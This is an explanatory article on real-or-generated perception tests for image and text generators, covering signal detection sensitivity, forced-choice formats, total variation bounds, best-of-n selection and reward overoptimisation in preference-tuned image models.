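# Real-or-Generated Tests as an Absolute Measure of Unnatural Output

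## What a real-or-generated test asks and how its score is read

In a real-or-generated test, or realness test, people judge which items in a mixture are real and which are machine-made. Most of the work concerns images, but the items can also be text, voice recordings or video clips. Researchers mainly use these tests to find out how closely a generator imitates its training data. The tests might also show whether a generator has drifted away from real data because its developers trained it to please people.

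### Generators, preference rewards and overoptimisation

An image generator is a program that learns from a large collection of pictures and then produces new ones, nowadays usually from a written prompt. The first stage of training is meant to make the new pictures show roughly the same spread of subjects, colours and lighting as the collection. The result is the base model. Developers then often tune the base model so that people like its pictures more. Asking people about every picture would take too long, so developers collect many human choices between pairs of images and train a second model to predict those choices. The second model's score for a picture is called a preference reward, and tuning adjusts the generator to raise this score.

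*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this route, from pairwise choices to a reward model to reinforcement learning, as standard for language models. Image researchers adopted it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists HPS, PickScore and ImageReward as common preference rewards for images. HPS and PickScore adapt CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and ImageReward builds on a similar model, BLIP.

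A preference reward is an inexact stand-in for human judgement, partly because people often disagree about which picture is better. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates between annotators of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for the dataset behind HPS. The reward models also have their own biases. According to Shen and colleagues, HPS favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed ones. Reward models can also miss visible faults. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, with both images in a pair made for the same prompt but only one having a visible structural fault. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs, close to the 101 expected by chance.

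Training that rewards a quirk produces more of it. Reward overoptimisation, which most of the image literature calls "reward hacking", means training a generator so far towards a proxy reward that the reward keeps rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tuned a generator on one reward and tracked PickScore as an independent check. Both scores rose at first, but later PickScore stalled or fell while the training reward levelled off or began to fluctuate. PickScore is itself a preference reward, so the curves only show two proxies diverging. But the images changed too. People appeared in scenes whose prompts had not mentioned any, and the style drifted towards anime unless the prompt specified a photograph.

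For example, when Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS, it produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, and with more emphasis on colour the images became oversaturated and unrealistic. Many people have seen a milder form of this in everyday use. The blog essay *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes an "AI look" that several companies' products share: shiny, bright pictures with waxy skin and too much background blur. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of a model meant to avoid that look, calls oversaturated textures a known issue in the field. The look alone does not prove that a preference reward caused it, but Shen and colleagues point to earlier work in which reward models gave higher scores to smooth images with little detail, and training on such a signal would make skin look waxier.

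What a test can catch depends on how failure is defined. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as reward scores increasing while humans judge the images to be of lower quality or to contain undesirable patterns. Under that definition, an output counts as a failure only if people dislike something about it. Yet *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that generators tuned on preference rewards often collapse onto recurring styles, colours or visual templates. The usual safeguard, a penalty for straying from the base model, mainly changed how long the collapse took in that work. Runs with and without the penalty looked much alike once they had reached similar rewards. A generator that keeps making the same attractive portrait no longer matches the variety of real data, even if no viewer objects to any single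 portrait.

### Why a preference vote has no zero point

Developers usually compare generators by preference vote, in which people see one picture from each and pick the better one. *UI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of design tools, uses paired votes because absolute ratings are noisy. Raters interpret the scale differently and anchor on different examples, and choosing between two outputs avoids both problems.

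The price is that a vote only ever yields a difference. The usual way of turning votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025) writes as

P(i beats j) = aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ)

where each a is the strength of one competitor. Strengths of 3 and 2 predict that the first competitor wins 60% of the votes. So do strengths of 300 and 200. Multiply every strength by the same number and no prediction changes, which means that no quantity of votes can fix where "good" or "realistic" begins on the scale. If two companies tune on the same reward and both end up with waxy skin, the vote between them can stay at 60 to 40 throughout. Votes may even lose the relative information when everything on offer is bad: the raters of 3D reconstructions in that same work tended to rank all solutions below some quality threshold as equals.

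Adding real photographs to the vote as another competitor would supply a reference point, but people would still be judging which picture they like, and someone can prefer the glossier of two pictures while knowing it is fake. In a realness test, people instead judge whether each item is real or generated. Every answer is therefore right or wrong, and the real items stay the same whichever generator is being tested. If both companies' portraits look visibly waxy, viewers can identify both as generated.

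### One item or two

Realness tests come in two formats. In the yes/no format, the viewer sees one item at a time and judges whether it is real or generated. In the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) format, the viewer sees a real item and a generated one, side by side or in turn, and must say which is real.

People often call any task with two possible answers "two-alternative" or "forced-choice", so readers have to check whether each trial showed one item or two. The best-known protocol for testing image generators, *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), is a yes/no test in which viewers saw images one at a time, half of them real. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ran both formats on the same set of faces. They call the single-face experiment the "forced-choice task" and only the paired one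 "2AFC".

In a yes/no test, a viewer may lean towards one answer regardless of what appears, and this response bias lowers the proportion of correct answers. *Visual processing* describes the same effect in perception research, where an observer who is unwilling to report a faint stimulus gets a lower proportion correct than one who is willing to guess on weak evidence, without necessarily seeing any less. In a 2AFC test, the viewer cannot lean towards "real" because every trial contains one real item and one generated item. The viewer may still habitually choose the left side or the first interval, but random placement balances this out.

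Most perception laboratories favour 2AFC, as Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) report in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, but they also describe advantages of yes/no tasks. For the same number of trials, threshold estimates from yes/no tasks show only about 25–50% of the variability of those from forced-choice tasks, and untrained observers are often more comfortable giving a yes/no answer than making a compulsory choice. These findings come from the detection of faint visual signals, so the exact figures may not hold for portraits. Pairs in a 2AFC test also need matching. Gray and colleagues paired faces that appeared to share a gender and ethnicity, so that viewers would compare realness rather than other obvious differences. A yes/no test is also closer to ordinary life, where people see a picture without one known to be real beside it.

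### From percentages to sensitivity

The simplest score is the detection rate, which is the percentage of judgements that are correct across real and generated items. When half the items are real, a viewer who guesses gets 50%. HYPE reports the error rate instead, so a higher HYPE score means a better generator.

The detection rate depends on both how well viewers can distinguish real images from generated ones and how far they lean towards one answer. Signal detection theory separates the two with a simple model of the viewer. In this model, each image gives an impression of realness that falls somewhere on a single scale. Impressions of real images scatter around one average and impressions of generated images around another, with the same bell-shaped spread. The viewer sets a cut-off and answers "real" to everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance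 between the two averages in standard deviations. The position of the cut-off is the response bias, which can change without changing d′.

Only two percentages are necessary to recover d′:

d′ = z(reals called real) − z(fakes called real)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Half the sum of the same two z values measures the bias, and a positive result means a leaning towards "real".

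Zhou and colleagues published the two percentages for each generator they tested. One was StyleGAN, a face generator trained on FFHQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs from Flickr. They sampled it with truncation, which draws only from near the centre of the generator's range to get cleaner but less varied faces. Viewers called 73.2% of the real faces and 28.4% of the generated faces real. The z values are 0.62 and −0.57, so d′ is about 1.2 and the bias is a negligible 0.02. Viewers caught the other 71.6% of the generated faces, so the detection rate is the average of 73.2% and 71.6%, or 72.4%.

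The same viewers would have scored higher if they had been shown pairs. A 2AFC viewer compares two impressions and picks the higher one. The difference between them averages d′, but because each impression has its own noise, the spread of the difference is √2 times that of a single impression. The viewer is therefore expected to choose correctly Φ(d′/√2) of the time, where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. For a d′ of 1.2, this is about 80%, while an unbiased yes/no viewer gets Φ(d′/2), or about 72%. The two formats thus give scores eight points apart for the same generator and the same viewers.

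| d′ | Yes/no detection rate, no bias | 2AFC detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.2 | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

A generator with a 75% detection rate in a yes/no test is easier to spot than one with 75% in a 2AFC test, so anyone who ranks generators using percentages from both formats will put some in the wrong order. Bias widens the gap between the formats. Suppose the FFHQ viewers had kept their d′ of 1.2 but had been so reluctant to call a face generated that they called 97% of the real faces real. They would then have called about 75% of the generated faces real too, and their detection rate would have dropped to 61%. In a 2AFC test, it would still have been near 80%.

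Bias is clearer in the second HYPE case. On CelebA-64, a set of face pictures only 64 pixels wide, viewers called 60.7% of the real faces real and 62.2% of StyleGAN's. Because these rates are nearly the same, d′ is close to zero, at −0.04, while the bias is 0.29 towards "real". Without the result for real faces, the 62.2% could be misread as evidence that StyleGAN's faces looked more real than real ones. The test therefore has to include real items, and the score has to take the answers to them into account.

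Generated items can truly "beat reality", an effect called hyperrealism, in which viewers call them real more often than they call real items real. This makes d′ negative. Gray and colleagues found the effect with faces from StyleGAN3, a later version of the same generator. Untrained viewers of ordinary ability had an average d′ of about −0.49 with single faces. With pairs they were right only 42% of the time, which a tendency to answer "real" cannot explain. Viewers who are reliably wrong must be responding to some difference between the two kinds of picture but misinterpreting it, so a score below chance does not mean that generated pictures are extremely hard to detect.

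Their study also allows a rough check of the conversion, because it used the same faces in both formats, with different participants. From the average single-face d′, the formula predicts about 37% correct with pairs for those untrained viewers (the study found 42%), 48% for ordinary viewers after a short training (the study also found 48%), and 70% for trained "super-recognisers", people with exceptional face recognition (the study found 64%). The predictions put the groups in the right order and miss by up to six points. Most of the apparent benefit of pairs for the untrained paid volunteers comes from a difference in how accuracy was counted. Gray and colleagues report 31% "accuracy" with single faces, against 42% with pairs, but the 31% counts only the generated faces that viewers caught. The volunteers' average d′ and bias imply that they classified roughly 40% of all the single faces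 correctly, real and generated together.

Any d′ computed from published percentages is approximate, partly because the percentages pool viewers with different biases. If two viewers both have a d′ of 1.2, but one leans heavily towards "real" and the other equally heavily towards "generated", the d′ computed from their combined answers is about 0.95. HYPE's published rates pool 30 viewers per generator, so the true average sensitivity may be somewhat higher than the figures above. Sampling error matters more. The 95% interval for the FFHQ error rate ran from 22.9% to 32.4%, which puts the predicted 2AFC score anywhere from about 74% to 85%. Finally, the formula assumes that impressions of real and generated images are equally scattered. According to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, detection tasks often violate this assumption, because impressions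 scatter more on trials with a target than on trials without one. Something similar seems likely for generators that produce some flawless faces and some with mangled ears.

### How absolute the score is

A realness test has a fixed zero point. A d′ of 0, or a detection rate of 50% when half the items are real, means that these viewers did not tell these generated items from these real ones. That meaning is the same for a generator from 2019 as for one from this year, and the test doesn't require a second generator for comparison. The 50% figure depends on the mixture. With four real items for every generated one, a viewer who always answers "real" scores 80%, while d′ is still 0. The total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, also sets a mathematical limit on the detection rate any observer could achieve.

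A nonzero score depends on the whole set-up, not only the generator, and the choice of viewers makes a large difference. Zhou and colleagues admitted only people who had correctly sorted at least 65% of both the real and the generated images in a qualifying round, so HYPE measures the performance of fairly discerning viewers. In the single-face experiment of Gray and colleagues, average sensitivity to the same set of faces ranged from −0.49 for untrained ordinary viewers to 0.74 for super-recognisers who had spent about five minutes on training and feedback. The training also removed the viewers' bias towards answering "real". Even a score of zero therefore applies only to the viewers tested, because another group can plainly detect images that the first group judges at chance.

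The choice of real items matters just as much. As Zhou and colleagues note, hyperrealism is relative to the dataset, and some datasets already look less realistic because of low resolution or little variety. For StyleGAN with truncation, viewers' error rate was 50.7% on the tiny CelebA pictures and 27.6% on the sharp FFHQ ones. For overoptimised generators, the choice of photographs could decide the result, because an image is "too colourful" only in comparison with them. In the faces that Gray and colleagues used, the real photographs were slightly more saturated than the generated ones, so a viewer who took strong colour as a sign of a fake would have been wrong more often than right. A glossy generator may pass when its images are compared with retouched advertising portraits but fail when they are compared with ordinary snapshots.

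Scores can also depend on the display and the viewing time. HYPE has a timed variant that looks for the shortest exposure at which viewers still answer well, which averaged about 0.36 seconds for the FFHQ faces. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* kept its faces large enough to inspect and barred mobile phones, because its authors suspected that viewing conditions play an important role. Waxy skin is a matter of fine texture, which is hard to see on a small screen or at a quick glance. The safest way to find out what reward tuning did to a generator is to test it before and after tuning with the same kind of viewers, the same photographs and the same display, and to compare the two values of d′.

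## Theory: what a detection rate measures and what it cannot

Developers can compare d′ before and after tuning to see whether a particular group of viewers has become better or worse at spotting the generator's pictures. This comparison doesn't measure how far the pictures have moved from real ones overall, because viewers notice only some of the differences. The total variation distance (TV) accounts for every difference, and a short calculation relates it to the detection rate.

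### The best possible observer

Take a yes/no test in which half the items are real. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing picture x from the real data, and q(x) the probability that the generator produces it. Then

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible pictures. TV is 0 if the generator produces every picture exactly as often as it occurs in the real data, and 1 if the two have no pictures in common.

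Now imagine an observer who knows both probabilities for every picture. By Bayes' rule, picture x is real with probability p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so this observer does best by answering "real" whenever p(x) is larger than q(x) and "generated" otherwise. Each picture then adds the larger of its two probabilities to the correct answers, halved because each source supplies half of the items:

best detection rate = ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x))

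The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Over all pictures, the averages add up to 1 and the half-gaps add up to TV, which gives

best detection rate = ½ + ½·TV

Blau and Michaeli (2017) based their definition of perceptual quality on this formula in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. They studied programs that restore blurred or noisy photographs and measured how natural the results look by how often the best possible observer could tell them from real photographs.

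Human viewers can at most equal that observer, so their detection rate puts a floor under the distance:

TV ≥ |2·(detection rate) − 1|

The absolute value is needed because a viewer who is reliably wrong could become reliably right by swapping the two answers. A detection rate of 40% (hyperrealism) is therefore as good evidence of a difference as one of 60%.

For StyleGAN's FFHQ faces, the 72.4% detection rate in HYPE means that the total variation distance (TV) is at least 0.45, or at least 0.35 at the lower end of the 95% interval. For the tiny CelebA faces, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.015, which is compatible with either no difference or a very large one. Different viewers give different lower bounds for the same pictures, and the highest is the most informative. The untrained volunteers in the study by Gray and colleagues classified roughly 40% of the single faces correctly.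 Reversing their answers would make about 60% correct, so TV is at least about 0.2. The trained super-recognisers' d′ of 0.74 corresponds to about 64% correct, which raises the lower bound to nearly 0.3.

Scores from pairs need a different conversion, because a pair gives the viewer two chances to notice something. If the two pictures are drawn independently, there is a probability of (1 − TV)² that both come from the part the two distributions share, in which case the viewer can only guess. A score of a in a 2AFC test therefore implies only that TV ≥ 1 − √(1 − |2a − 1|). A score of 75% implies a TV of at least 0.5 in a yes/no test, but only 0.29 in a 2AFC test.

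A detection rate sets a floor on the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images, but the true distance can be far higher. Pixel brightness is stored as a binary number, and nobody can see its last digit. If that digit is 0 at some pixel in half of all real photographs, but a generator always writes 0 there, TV is already 0.5 and the best observer scores 75%. With ten independent pixels of this kind, TV exceeds 0.999. Human viewers would still score 50%. A high detection rate therefore proves that a generator's output is far from real data, but a rate near 50% doesn't show how far it is. A large TV also isn't necessarily a fault that matters.

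TV also counts differences in subject matter. If the real photographs mostly show kitchens and the generated ones mostly show castles, an observer can score well by looking only at the subject. Researchers who want to measure realism have to match the subjects, for example by comparing real and generated pictures for the same captions.

### Selecting for reward, even with a perfect reward

Selecting for reward changes the distribution of outputs even when the reward is exactly right, although overoptimised output is usually explained by flaws in the reward. In best-of-n sampling, a generator produces n pictures for each request and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This changes the distribution even if the generator matches the real data perfectly and the reward measures people's preferences without error.

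A picture's rank u is the share of real pictures with a lower reward. For a single draw, all ranks are equally likely. The best of n pictures ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the selected distribution this way, from n uniform random numbers. The slope of uⁿ, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is how much more often a picture of rank u appears after selection than before. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same expression in a more general setting. Both papers concern language models, but the mathematics does not depend on what the generator makes.

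An observer who knows the reward should answer "generated" wherever n·uⁿ⁻¹ is above 1, which is at ranks above

u = n^(−1/(n−1))

A share u of the real pictures lies below this cut-off, but only a share uⁿ of the selected ones. The difference between the two shares is the total variation distance:

TV = u − uⁿ = u(1 − 1/n)

At n = 2, the cut-off is the median reward, TV is 0.25 and the observer is right 62.5% of the time. The observer's accuracy rises to about 74% at n = 4 and about 89% at n = 16. Yet every picture the generator delivers could be real. A viewer who looks for waxy skin or malformed hands finds them as often as in real photographs, or less often if the reward penalises them.

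A preference vote would record this selection only as an improvement. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the picture selected from n beats an ordinary one with probability n/(n + 1), so it wins 80% of votes at n = 4 and 94% at n = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that selection raises the reward of the worst outputs as well as the average. If the reward really is what people want, the person who receives the picture is no worse off, but the generator's pictures no longer match the distribution of real ones.

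Selection can even produce hyperrealism. If the reward is attractiveness and a viewer takes any picture of above-average attractiveness for a photograph, then at n = 4 the viewer calls half of the real pictures real, but 94% of the selected ones. The viewer's detection rate is then 28%.

Because real generators start out with faults, selection can move them first closer to the data and then away from it. For example, a generator might spoil half of its pictures in some visible way and be otherwise perfect, with a reward that ranks every spoiled picture below every sound one. The last two columns of the table compare the best observer with a viewer who catches all visible faults and accepts everything else as real.

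| Pictures per request (n) | Perfect generator, best observer | Half-spoiled generator, best observer | Half-spoiled generator, fault-spotting viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 74% | 63% | 53% |
| 16 | 89% | 82% | 50% |

The best observer's detection rate falls to about 61% at n = 3 and then rises, while the fault-spotting viewer's rate keeps falling. Someone who ran a realness test with fault-spotting viewers would conclude that more selection always made the generator more realistic, although at n = 16 it is further from the data than it was at the start.

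Blau and Michaeli give an example from image restoration where the target is also sensible. They built images out of small tiles, each either blank or showing a handwritten digit, added noise, and restored each tile by choosing the most probable original. A blank tile had a prior probability of 1 in 11, while each digit image had a prior probability of 1 in 59,400. As the noise increased, more of the restored tiles were blank. Each blank tile was a valid member of the dataset, but the restored images contained far too many of them.

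### What reward tuning aims at

Most developers change the generator itself instead of filtering its output. They typically maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the tuned generator's pictures, where p now stands for the base model and q for the tuned one. The distribution that maximises this objective is the tilted distribution

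q(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence between whatever distribution the developer tries and the tilted one. A divergence is never negative, so the best choice is the one that makes it zero. Notation varies between papers, and in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* β multiplies the reward, so a large β there means strong tuning.

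*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a randomised version of best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with higher-reward candidates more likely to be chosen. The method's average reward also approaches that of the tilted distribution, with a relative error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

If the base model matches the real data and the rewards of its pictures follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the tilt translates directly into d′. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(r/β) moves it up by σ²/β without changing its width. This shift is σ/β standard deviations, which is the d′ of an observer who can read off the reward. In a yes/no test, this observer gets 69% at β = σ, 84% at β = σ/2, and 93% at β = σ/3. Real rewards won't follow a bell curve exactly, particularly in the upper tail that strong tuning exploits.

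The tilted distribution changes how often each picture appears but never adds one that the base model could not produce. As β shrinks, the pictures with the highest rewards make up more of the output. The tilted distribution may also explain why, in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, runs with and without a penalty looked much alike once they had reached similar rewards. For a given base model and reward function, each level of average reward corresponds to one tilted distribution. If both runs passed near these distributions as their rewards rose, the penalty would mostly affect when they reached a given reward. This is only a plausible reading, because actual training can miss these distributions altogether.

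### Why a probable picture may not look real

TV compares whole distributions, so it does not score single pictures. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, shows that a picture's probability under a good model of real data does not work as such a score. He calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from the process that produces real images. If a program simulates tosses of a coin with a very slight bias towards heads, the most probable sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a bug.

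Information theorists have a better-known criterion, typicality, which requires a sample to be about as probable as samples usually are. This rules out the all-heads sequence for the biased coin if the sequence is long enough, but not for a fair coin. Every sequence of fair tosses has the same probability, so even a thousand heads in a row counts as typical. For an image made of random noise, Theis shows that optimising typicality would adjust the contrast but leave any pattern in the pixels unchanged.

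In his diagnosis, both criteria start from the wrong end. They assume that the picture came from the real distribution and measure how usual it is, when the point is to find out whether it came from there. That requires a comparison with other possible origins. His proposal is the universal critic, a function that gives a high score to unrealistic pictures:

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

With logarithms to base 2, the first term is the number of bits an ideal compression scheme for real data would need to encode x. The second, K(x), is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A sequence of 1,000 heads would take 1,000 bits under a scheme for fair coins, but a program of perhaps a few dozen bits can print it, so U is well above 900. For an ordinary random sequence, no program is much shorter than the sequence, so U is near zero or negative.

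The critic is "universal" because it needs no advance knowledge of the generator. Up to a constant, it compares the real distribution with a mixture of all distributions that a computer could produce, weighted toward simple ones. No computer can calculate K(x) exactly, so the critic is a theoretical standard, though rough versions exist. Theis cites Serrà and colleagues, who replaced K(x) with the size of the image after lossless compression, for instance as a PNG file, and detected outliers much better than with probability alone.

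Even this powerful critic fails to detect some generators when it receives one picture at a time. If a generator has memorised its training photographs and returns one at random, describing the generator means describing every photograph in the set, so it offers no short alternative explanation for any single picture. Theis accepts this result because a person couldn't tell a single training photograph from a new one either.

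### What more pictures add

The critic becomes more powerful if it scores a batch of B pictures together. Write D for the KL divergence between the generator and real data, in bits per picture, and C for the number of bits it takes to describe the generator. Theis proves that the average score of a batch is at least

B·D − C

Each picture adds evidence, but the penalty for the explanation applies only once, so the average score per picture approaches D as B increases. A critic with unlimited pictures therefore measures the full distance between the distributions.

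For best-of-n sampling from a perfect generator, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 0.28 bits per picture at n = 2 and 0.92 bits at n = 4. If "this generator picks whatever the reward favours" took 30 bits to describe (a made-up figure), the bound would turn positive after about 108 pictures at n = 2 and about 33 at n = 4. With fewer pictures, the bound does not guarantee that the critic finds anything.

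Theis argues that a batched critic is also a better model of a human rater than automatic measures that score single images, because a rater working through a stream of pictures remembers the earlier ones. TV is the other extreme, corresponding to an observer who has already studied infinitely many examples from the generator. People fall between the two, since they start with a good idea of what real photographs look like and learn about the generator as they go.

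A detection rate can depend partly on how many of a generator's pictures each viewer sees. A study that shows 1,000 people one picture each collects as many judgements as one that shows 10 people 100 pictures each, but only viewers in the second study could notice that the generated portraits all have the same lighting.

### Generators that repeat themselves

Single-item judgements are weakest when a generator loses variety. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives the argument for text. Suppose real sentences are spread evenly over some set, and a judge knows this set but not the generator. The sensible rule is to call a sentence real if it belongs to the set. The detection rate is then 50% both for a generator that reproduces the whole set and for one that repeats a single sentence from it.

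Such a judge can miss a very large difference between real and generated output. Suppose that real portraits come in ten equally common styles and a generator produces flawless portraits in only one of them. TV is 0.9. A viewer who accepts all ten styles as real scores 50%. But a viewer who has worked out which style the generator uses can reach a detection rate of 95% on the same pictures by calling every portrait in that style generated, which catches all the fakes and misjudges a tenth of the real ones.

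Raters in an ordinary session would soon detect a generator that always returns the same image, as Theis notes, even if the image looks realistic by itself. Milder repetition is much harder to detect. If a generator picks uniformly from 1,000 images, a viewer who sees 50 of its pictures has about a 71% chance of seeing an exact duplicate. With 100,000 images, the chance falls to about 1%, although they are a negligible fraction of the photographs that could exist and the total variation distance (TV) is still close to 1. Reward-tuned generators tend to repeat styles and compositions, not exact pixels, so a viewer also has to decide whether ten similar portraits in a row are suspicious or just what people photograph.

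Recent work on image compression turns this into theorems. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) starts from the observation that people quickly find faults in single images but miss many differences between whole collections. Nobody could tell by eye whether a collection was drawn from all natural images or from a very large fixed set of them, or whether it compressed slightly better than normal under JPEG.

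They therefore require that decompressed data satisfy every critic that a computer could run, a condition they call algorithmic realism. One such critic checks the longest run of heads in a sequence of coin tosses. In 1,000 fair tosses, the longest run is usually around ten, but people who invent a "random" sequence make the runs too short. Another critic might check how often a particular pattern occurs. To meet the condition, no critic's average score can grow without limit as the data get longer.

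Under this requirement, whether missing variety matters depends on the batch size. A deterministic compression program that stores each item in a fixed number of bits can produce only a fixed set of outputs. If it compresses 1,000 fair coin tosses into 500 bits, it can return at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so its distance from the real distribution is practically 1. Hamdi and colleagues prove that such programs can still meet the requirement with optimal compression, as long as the batch does not grow exponentially with the length of the data. With large enough batches, the requirement becomes equivalent to matching the real distribution exactly, so the program needs a source of randomness.

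In *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) treat batch size as a setting that ranges from judging single samples to comparing full distributions. They acknowledge that the theory is idealised. It assumes long sequences of independent symbols, which photographs are not, so it can't be used to work out how many portraits a viewer needs to see. Even so, a shortage of variety can be enormous in TV and still be undetectable in any batch of practical size. A generator stuck in one of ten styles is much easier to detect, because a few dozen pictures side by side would reveal the problem.

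### Adding the generator's own probabilities

HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), a measure from Hashimoto and colleagues, detects lost variety without asking people to study large batches. The best observer needs only two numbers per item, its probability in the real data and its probability under the generator. People can roughly judge the first but have no access to the second, which a language model can calculate. HUSE combines human judgments of the first with the model's values for the second.

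HUSE plots each sentence as a point on a plane, using one human measurement and one from the model. The human measurement is the average rating from 20 crowdworkers of how "typical" the sentence is, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a collection of Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a sentence actually occurred, so it was a good substitute for the unknown real probability. The model measurement is the logarithm of the model's own probability for the sentence, divided by the sentence's length. A classifier then uses the 16 nearest other sentences to predict whether each sentence is human or generated. The HUSE score is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means indistinguishable and 0 means perfectly distinguishable. HUSE-Q is a separate score that uses the human ratings alone.

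The main experiment lowered the model's sampling temperature, a common way to get cleaner text. At temperature t, the model picks each word with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/t, so setting t below 1 favours words that were already likely. For a single word, this is a tilted distribution whose reward is the model's own log-probability. The results for two tasks, converted into detection rates, were as follows.

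| Task and temperature | Classifier with human ratings only | Classifier with ratings and model probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, t = 1.0 | 71% | 73.5% |
| News headlines, t = 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Chat replies, t = 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Chat replies, t = 0.7 | 54% | 75.5% |

Judged by human ratings alone, the lower temperature almost solved both tasks. Adding the model's probabilities showed that it had made the text easier to tell from human writing, and much easier for headlines, because the model produced a narrow range of safe sentences. A system that completed stories by copying the most relevant ending from its training data was even easier to detect. The classifier reached 76.5% with ratings alone, and it separated the system's endings from human ones perfectly when it also had some measure of the system's probabilities.

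These percentages come from a classifier that had the labels of all the other sentences and the pooled ratings of 20 people, so individual viewers in a realness test would probably do worse. Each comparison also used only 100 human and 100 generated sentences. For a sample of that size, the drop in HUSE from 0.53 to 0.26 for headlines is large, but the drop from 0.56 to 0.49 for chat replies could be noise. Like any detection rate, HUSE can show that a generator is poor but not that it is good, because a classifier with more information might still find a difference.

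Whether lost variety matters depends on the use. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that a few good outputs are enough for some tasks, while open-ended tasks such as dialogue and storytelling need the whole range. With pictures, too, someone who wants a single birthday card loses nothing if the generator has only one style, but a company that uses generated faces to test its software needs them to vary.

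HUSE does not transfer directly to images, because a generator such as StyleGAN produces a face without calculating its probability. For reward-tuned generators, the theory suggests using the reward score instead. Under the tilted distribution, the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) equals r(x)/β minus a constant, so the reward score alone contains everything an observer could use to tell the tuned model from its base model. A researcher could train the same kind of classifier on the human ratings and reward scores of real and generated pictures. If the classifier were much better than viewers at telling the two apart, the tuning would have moved the generator in a direction that viewers accept as real.

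## Controlled benchmarks that draw images at random

The theory assumes that the generated items in a test are a random draw from the generator's output. If someone picks the items, the score also depends on their choices. *Deep Koalarization* (2017) tested a program that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The researchers chose nine recoloured pictures that they believed could fool people and asked 41 people "Fake or real?". About 46% of the answers to the recoloured pictures were wrong, but that figure describes the program's best work rather than its usual output. Most tests meant for comparing generators avoid this problem by drawing pictures at random.

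### Early tests of realism

*Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (Denton, Chintala and colleagues, 2015) tested a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Fifteen volunteers judged real photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide, and pictures from several generators trained on it. Each picture appeared for between 50 milliseconds and 2 seconds before a grey mask replaced it. The volunteers called over 90% of the real photographs real, compared with about 40% of the best generator's pictures and at most 10% of an older GAN's. The first two rates imply a d′ of roughly 1.5 for the best generator.

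In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to tell generated CIFAR-10 pictures from real ones, shown in equal numbers. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, while the researchers themselves scored above 95%. The workers' score implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.57 between generated and real pictures, and the researchers' score implies a TV above 0.9. Salimans and colleagues suspected that the workers didn't know the dataset well enough or weren't sufficiently motivated. They found that results changed drastically when they told raters about their mistakes, because the raters learned which flaws to look for.

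Workers correctly labeled handwritten digits as real or generated in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, and Salimans and colleagues called the generated digits indistinguishable from real ones. But guessing on 2,000 independent votes would usually score within about 2.2 points of 50%, so there may have been a slight visible difference.

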